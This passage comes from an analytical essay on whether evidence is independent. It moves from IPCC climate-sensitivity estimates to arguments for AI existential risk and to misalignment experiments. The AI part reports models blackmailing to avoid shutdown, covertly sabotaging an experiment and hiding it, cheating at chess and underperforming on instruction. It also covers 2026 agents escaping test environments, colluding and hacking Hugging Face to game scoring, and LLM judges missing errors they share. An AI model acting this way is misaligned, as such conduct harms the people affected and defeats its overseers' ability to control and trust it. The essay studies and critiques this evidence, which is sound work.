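The pattern effect may be a bigger problem than double-counting. Models do not reproduce the geographical pattern of recent warming, and the IPCC thinks it more likely than not that internal variability has made estimates of sensitivity based on post-1970s warming too low. If so, even if nobody had tuned a model to the record, the same observations could lead scientists to reject high-sensitivity models too readily, which would make the projections too low as well.

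The constraint also doesn't correct most other projections, such as those of regional rainfall. For these, the report generally used the unweighted range of models. The IPCC therefore corrected its projections most where it had the best observations, rather than where a shared error was most likely.

### What the IPCC calls independent

The IPCC's wording on independence is less consistent than its methods. At the start of the 2021 report, Chen and colleagues attribute the strength of IPCC assessments to independent lines of evidence, without defining independence. Later in the chapter, they introduce methods for comparing "multiple, independent climate models", but a few pages after that they warn that models share code and formulas and may "not be fully independent".

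The IPCC is more careful in the chapter on sensitivity. It usually refers to "multiple lines of evidence" without calling them independent, and it names some of the overlaps. For example, it notes that energy budget estimates and some emergent constraints both use observed warming. This is more informative than a general claim of independence, because readers can see that an error in the observed warming would affect both results.

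Even in that chapter, the IPCC refers to the "independence" of estimates from the last ice age and from earlier warm periods. The climates were different, and much of the evidence comes from different proxies and sources for past carbon dioxide. But scientists often use climate models to convert scattered local temperatures into a global average in both cases, so a fault in that step could affect both estimates.

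## How many separate arguments are there for AI risk?

There are fewer separate arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe than published lists suggest. The ten arguments on one list reduce to about four ways a disaster could happen and three general reasons to expect one, and most of them assume that AI will become far more capable than people. This overlap can make the risk lower or higher than a calculation that ignores it would suggest, depending on whether the arguments describe alternative routes to disaster, steps along one route, or reasons to believe one claim.

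### Ten arguments and the premises they share

The list is *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) by AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some use different concepts to describe the same path to the same disaster.

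Three premises come up repeatedly: that AI becomes far more capable than people at important tasks, that AI systems pursue goals of their own, and that power is useful for most goals, so systems with goals will tend to seek it. Philosophers call a broader version of the last premise instrumental convergence, the idea that certain subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help with a wide variety of final goals. The table involves some judgement because some of the arguments' premises are unstated.

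| Argument | Far more capable AI | Goals of its own | Power useful for most goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly competent systems pursue goals that are bad for people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI dominates humans as humans dominate other species | Yes | Implied | Implied |
| People hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | Yes | No | No |
| Events move too fast for people to control | Yes | No | No |
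| AI gives some people the power to impose their values | Yes | No | No |
| AI helps people develop catastrophic technologies | No | No | No |
| AI makes dangerous competition more intense | No | No | No |
| Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work | Yes | No | No |
| Large impacts bring large risks | Yes | No | No |
| Experts think the risk is real | Depends on their reasons | Depends on their reasons | Depends on their reasons |

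The first seven rows describe about four routes to disaster: AI systems seize power, people lose control without any system seeking power, people misuse AI, or competition drives everyone into danger. The last three rows are reasons to expect trouble of some kind. The AI Impacts wiki makes a similar distinction, listing expert opinion and large impacts as evidence that doesn't point to specific scenarios.

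Misuse is the clearest example of an argument that needs none of the three premises. To help someone make a biological weapon, an AI has to be good at the relevant science, but it doesn't have to surpass human abilities in general or have any goals.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set misuse aside and review two arguments that have influenced philosophers. The Problem of Power-Seeking is that some AI systems may seek and gain power to achieve their goals, and come into conflict with people over resources. The Singularity Hypothesis is that once AI can contribute to AI research, it will improve rapidly until it far exceeds human ability.

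The Singularity Hypothesis supports a premise of the power-seeking argument rather than describing a separate route to disaster, because rapid improvement would matter mainly by producing systems that could take power. The premise also has support that doesn't depend on rapid improvement. Bales and colleagues note that large numbers of copied systems could gain power by cooperating, and that people might give AI power voluntarily, for example by letting it control military drones. Someone who rejects the Singularity Hypothesis therefore has less reason to worry about power-seeking, but still has some.

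### Alternative routes to disaster

Suppose four routes to disaster each have a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Now suppose all four depend on the same premise, which has a 20% chance of being true, and each route has a 50% chance if it is. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 19%.

Adding a fifth route, also with a 10% chance, would raise the total from 18.8% to only 19.4% if it needed the same premise, but to 27% if it didn't. Adding misuse to an estimate based on power-seeking therefore raises it more than adding another way for a power-seeking system to succeed.

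In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, described several ways AI could kill people that share a premise. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him on designed viruses, cyberattacks and "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". All of these assume that an AI system wants to get rid of people. The number of ways matters a great deal if one does, but it isn't evidence that one will.

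The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with good forecasting records, has measured how much one common premise matters. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked its panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. These were the medians:

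| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 in the short run and by 5 over the century. The multiple may be smaller over the century because AI that improves slowly before 2030 could still become very capable later. So even the 2% figure doesn't show how much risk would remain if AI never became very capable.

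To combine the two columns, we would need the probability of rapid progress. In an earlier survey of the panel, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030, according to the corrected wording in *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel. That figure isn't the probability of rapid progress, because an expert could be nearly certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect some colleagues to disagree.

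### Steps in one argument

A single route to disaster may need several things to happen, and dependence between them usually raises the estimated probability that they all will. If an argument has six steps, each 80% likely to be true, the probability that all six are true is 26% (0.8⁶) if the steps are independent, and 80% if they are fully correlated, meaning they are either all true or all false.

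Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control or easier to control, and each step has a 95% probability of being true if it is hard and 65% if it is easier. Each step still has an overall probability of 80%, but the probability that all six are true is 41%. If the first five turned out to be true, we would have good reason to think that AI is hard to control, and the probability of the sixth would rise to 91%.

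The best-known argument of this kind is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power would allow it to do | 65% |
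| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

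Multiplying these gives about 5%. The multiplication is correct even if the premises are strongly related, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The probabilities are hard to choose. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises were true, and so may underestimate how correlated the premises are. He made some allowance for this, writing, for example, that the chance of very damaging failures goes up a lot once we assume that safe systems are much harder to build and that there are strong incentives to build AI systems anyway. But if the right figures for the fourth and fifth premises were 80% and 60%, the result would be 9.5%, nearly double his.

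David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of these arguments, identifies a more specific connection in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The leading arguments for two of the premises, that safe systems are hard to build and that unsafe ones will seek power, both appeal to instrumental convergence. Suppose instrumental convergence has an even chance of being true, and that each premise has a probability of 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it isn't. Each premise then has a probability of 0.5, but both are true with a probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence would weaken both premises, and so weaken the case for AI risk more than an objection to just one would, but if instrumental convergence holds, both premises become more likely.

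Splitting an argument into more steps can also make the final probability artificially low, if people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. To check this, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Both estimates also reflect the same person's beliefs. His result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises.

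His estimate is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a disaster could happen even if some of the premises are false. Misuse and other routes to disaster would add to the total risk.

### Several reasons for one claim

How much several arguments together support a claim depends partly on whether they share assumptions. In the earlier worked example, three agreeing lines of evidence that shared an assumption would raise a claim's probability from 5% to 17%, while three independent lines would raise it to 50%.

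Bales and colleagues describe three reasons to expect that advanced AI will have goals:

- Goals help a system carry out complex tasks, so developers may build them in deliberately.
- Because goals are useful, a system may acquire them during training for complex tasks, even if nobody intended it.
- If a system's choices don't fit together in the right way, others can exploit it. According to what are called coherence arguments, an advanced system will avoid this by acting as if it were pursuing a goal as effectively as it can.

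The first two reasons both assume that complex tasks require goals. The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees, arguing that people can build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. If he is right, both reasons are much weaker. The coherence arguments don't depend on goals being useful for particular tasks, and their critics instead dispute the link between avoiding exploitation and pursuing a goal. The three reasons are therefore closer to two separate arguments.

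A reader on the forum LessWrong noticed a similar problem when discussing *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The reader suggested asking how far each argument, taken alone, would move a person's estimate, but advised against asking for a likelihood ratio for each, because the ratios are "not conditionally independent" and so people couldn't simply multiply them.

It is also hard to assign a likelihood ratio to an argument. An observation may be improbable if a claim is false, but the existence of a persuasive argument for the claim may not be. If many clever people look for reasons to believe something, they will probably find some that sound good whether or not it is true. Another argument is then little extra evidence, unless it draws attention to facts that people had overlooked.

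### Are the experts independent witnesses?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, respondents' median probability that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18%.

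That doubling may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in a hundred had chosen a number below 10%, the median would have been below 10% too.

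The 1,489 people in the pooled figures are not 1,489 independent pieces of evidence. If the errors in their estimates have a correlation of just 0.1, then by the earlier formula for correlated estimates, their average is about as precise as the average of ten independent estimates. Nobody knows the actual correlation, but the researchers attend the same conferences, use the same systems and have presumably heard many of the same arguments.

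Another part of the survey shows an error that affects the whole group. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. It also asked when people could automate every occupation, and respondents gave that a 50% chance by 2098. The two questions are so similar that at least one set of answers must be badly wrong, and surveying more people would not correct it.

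The sample has problems too. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been either more or less likely to reply than the others. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

Warnings from people at the same AI company may not be independent of each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Coxon was partly describing what his colleagues believe, so counting both statements may count Hubinger's belief twice. Both men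 may know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but as colleagues they would know many of the same things.

The best-known writers on AI risk are also closely connected. AI Impacts names 13 people who have discussed at least one of the ten arguments favourably. One of them, Carlsmith, thanks six of the others for comments on drafts of his report. This doesn't show that they copied each other, and people who comment on a draft often disagree with it. But Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about these issues are "heavily selected for being concerned about them", and he expects this to bias his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

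Expert opinion also overlaps with the other nine arguments on the list because, as one LessWrong reader pointed out, the experts were not persuaded by expert opinion. People who haven't studied the arguments can reasonably rely on expert opinion instead, but for those who have, it adds evidence only to the extent that the experts know something the arguments leave out or are better at judging them than they are.

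*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists, some concerned about AI and others sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. They spent weeks exchanging evidence and arguments, but their estimates didn't move much. If they had disagreed mostly because they had different information, sharing it would have brought them closer together. Differences in general outlook therefore seem to matter more, and people with the same outlook are likely to make the same mistakes. However, the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the project can't show how sharply experts in general are divided.

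The two camps were closer on some questions than their estimates for this century suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years, so their disagreement with the other camp is partly about speed.

Disagreements can overlap just as arguments do. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down public statements about AI risk into individual claims and traces where pairs of speakers disagree. One pair is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and a critic who considers such arguments untestable and contradictory. The paper found four points of disagreement between them, two of which followed from the other two.

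### Do the sceptics' arguments share a premise?

Sceptics can also count one argument several times. Suppose four sceptical arguments each have a 30% chance of being right, and any one of them would rule out a disaster. If they are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one is right. If all four need the premise that present methods will stall, and that premise has a 40% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is right is at most 40%.

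Several of the objections that Bales and colleagues discuss don't need this premise:

- Drexler argues that advanced AI can do without goals.
- Dmitri Gallow argues that only some of the supposedly useful subgoals are useful for most goals.
- Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with general intelligence would reflect on its goals, and so might not keep a dangerous one.
- Steven Pinker argues that people design AI and can design it to be safe.

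These objections challenge different steps of the power-seeking argument, which fails if any necessary step fails. They are therefore more varied than a set of predictions that progress will slow down. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that even a system that wants power may not want it enough to destroy humanity, just as states seek power without obliterating every rival. But most of these objections, even if correct, give no reason to think misuse is less of a risk. In a talk listed in MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kirk-Giannini reassessed the case in light of recent philosophical challenges and concluded that there was still cause for serious concern.

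A lasting halt in AI progress would weaken nearly every argument on AI Impacts' list. Bales and colleagues cite three works that predict on empirical grounds that the rapid growth in AI's abilities will level off. Two date from 2012, before most of the progress of the deep learning era, so they are weak support for expecting a halt now. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, by an AI researcher, accepts that the risk is real but argues that it is far enough away for work on both capabilities and safety to continue. If that estimate is wrong, the main reason for continuing as before disappears, regardless of how many counter-arguments accompany it.

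Even if present methods stall, researchers may find others. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 19% thought present methods were enough. But 66% said that it already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must have held this view and also thought a breakthrough was needed. Those researchers don't seem to expect the need for a breakthrough to cause a long delay.

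## Is the evidence from AI experiments independent of the theory it tests?

AI experiments are only partly independent of the theory that AI systems will deceive people and seek power. Language models learn from text that includes the theory, and people who take it seriously write many of the test scenarios. The models that judge the results also make some of the same mistakes as the models being tested. These overlaps make the experiments weaker evidence about why systems misbehave and how often they would do so outside a test. They cast less doubt on the finding that systems sometimes misbehave. In 2026, several developers reported unauthorised actions that nobody had scripted.

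### Text about misbehaving AI

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then post-train it, using example conversations and rewards, to behave like a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes science fiction and research papers about AI that deceives people. A model may learn from these that an AI is likely to deceive, and then act deceptively when told it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means goals or behaviour the developers did not intend.

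Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small language model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added. These documents described AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

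Tice and colleagues then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The invented documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of these scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
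| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect, which did not carry over to the textbook questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% shows a general preference for misaligned actions. The drop to 31% is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI makes models behave worse, and the drop to 9% shows that text can have a large influence. But Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

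All four versions then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Even the version trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI did better than the ordinary one.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a partial replication that found a narrower effect. The researchers trained a larger model on some of the same documents, after pretraining instead of during it, and then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the documents about good and bad behaviour still had opposite effects, but the differences were smaller. In most conversation tests, the two sets of documents gave similar results. When the model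 had to carry out tasks on its own, average scores did not differ significantly between the two sets, or from those of a model trained on neither set.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, think pretraining explains one of the best-known failures, a 2025 test in which Claude blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training had mostly covered conversations, so when Claude had to act on its own it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

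Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail threats on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments support this only indirectly, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. A model could also have learned blackmail from the many people in human writing who scheme and threaten each other.

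Training an AI on such text is like tuning a climate model to past warming, because the expected result may already be in the system before the test. If Claude blackmailed someone because it had learned to do so from stories about AI, the blackmail is little evidence for instrumental convergence.

A climate model stands in for the planet, whereas a language model is itself the thing people are worried about. If it would blackmail someone in real use, it is dangerous whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting its future behaviour. Behaviour copied from stories should appear mainly in situations that resemble those stories, and better training text may remove it. Behaviour that follows from having goals should appear in more situations and be harder to train away.

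### Scenarios written to produce a failure

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without working out how often an ape would produce a sensible combination by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

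Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, too few controls, unclear theory, and language that attributes human intentions to models. They add that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group of overlapping authors, whose concern about AI may lead them to over-interpret results.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models could hide their abilities, but it may show only that models follow instructions. Another study they criticise reported that models often cheated at chess, but its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim for OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in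 74% of games.

They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model receives conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut down. Researchers could give the model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much, its failure to shut down is poor evidence that it is trying to preserve itself.

The criticism from Summerfield and colleagues is mainly about what existing experiments can establish. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future systems.

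### The blackmail test

One example Summerfield and colleagues give is Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment. The researchers gave models a job at a fictional company and access to its emails. A model could learn that it was about to be replaced and that an employee was having an affair, and some models threatened to reveal the affair. Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal.

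The researchers had already acknowledged this. Fortune (2025) quotes them as saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real situations usually offer more options. Both sides can therefore agree that the test shows what models can do, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

Models from several companies behaved the same way, which is the researchers' best reply to the charge that they built in the result. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, says in a comment that thezvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that he went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail someone, and was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model.

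Claude's blackmail is like a model's match to the data it was tuned on, because Lynch kept changing the scenario until the blackmail happened. The other models are more like data withheld from tuning, so their results are better evidence. Those results make it unlikely that the behaviour comes from a peculiarity of Anthropic's training. But the companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so the agreement can't show whether the cause is the text or something more fundamental about AI agents. Lynch also reports that either a conflict over goals or a threat of replacement was enough to produce misaligned behaviour, which partly answers the complaint about missing controls.

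In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) do more to meet the criticisms. They ran each new scenario 20 times per model and published how often each outcome occurred. In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory has objected to an experiment its managers want to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. One other model acted covertly in one run, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs combined.

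These counts are better evidence than anecdotes, but they don't measure how often models misbehave in normal use. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures, and they developed this scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They might have found similar behaviour in other models if they had adapted the scenario to those models. The number of runs is also small. By their statistical method, a model that never acted covertly in 20 runs could still do so up to 16% of the time.

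Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. There are too few runs to tell whether suspecting an evaluation changed its behaviour.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is when the model was trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples of good behaviour in scenarios resembling the blackmail test. This reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% when the examples also explained the values behind the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than some later models in situations unlike its training. Treating Sonnet 4.5's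 good test result as proof of general safety would be a form of double-counting.

Kutasov and colleagues achieved the same improvement by training Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Because those conversations look much less like the blackmail test, good behaviour in the test is stronger evidence that the training works more widely. They also used models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail study came out, so those models could not have read about it, though newer models may have.

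### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

| Set of models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
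|---|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

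The comparison with random answers probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose them more often.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree often just by being right:

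similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 81% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected from unrelated errors and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so it distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.

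Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models from other developers, so the trend doesn't simply reflect companies releasing several versions of one model. Both studies date from 2025, so neither can show whether the trend has continued.

These similarities matter because researchers often use one model to judge another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Better models resembled the judges more, which explained some of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that a judge counts a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake as the model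 it is marking.

In experiments on misalignment, a judge could miss bad behaviour for the same reason that the model under test failed to avoid it. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same 4% of actions. If the second judge misses 60% of what the first one misses, that share rises to 12%. Lynch and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the runs for their frequency counts, including runs by GPT-5.5 itself. The studies of shared errors don't show that those classifications are wrong, because they tested exam answers rather than judgements of misconduct, but they give researchers a reason to check a sample by hand.

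### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Some of the evidence from 2026 does not come from scenarios written to provoke misbehaviour. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its internal AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

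*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

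The attack was on a real company, so the objection that researchers invented a dramatic story does not apply. The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can act outside their instructions and coordinate while doing so. But the agents were working on a cybersecurity test, so breaking into computer systems was closer to their assigned task than it would be for an agent doing office work. The 700 agents are also not 700 independent cases, because they could read each other's messages.

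The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents had also escaped from restricted test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Reports from several companies make it unlikely that the problem is one developer's mistake. But in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, agents found a way to cheat on their tasks, and developers use similar training methods, which often reward a model for getting a high score. The incidents may therefore be repeated examples of one weakness. Nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally.

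Investigators can establish what the agents did more easily than why they did it. OpenAI first said the agents wanted the solutions, but METR concluded the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Seven percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so even the records need checking. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Its own investigators were unpaid, but they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and still depended on the company for access.

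How much the incidents support a theory depends on which alternative the theory is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening if AI systems tend to seek power, a 60% chance if they only tend to cheat for higher scores, and a 5% chance if developers can already keep AI systems within their instructions. The likelihood ratio would then be 18 for power-seeking over reliable control, but only 1.5 for power-seeking over cheating.

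The incidents don't settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Agents that break rules to pass a test might break more important ones if they had more power, but these agents' actions don't show that they wanted lasting control over people or could have kept it. Rule-breaking by agents that had no score to improve would be better evidence of power-seeking than another case of cheating on a test.
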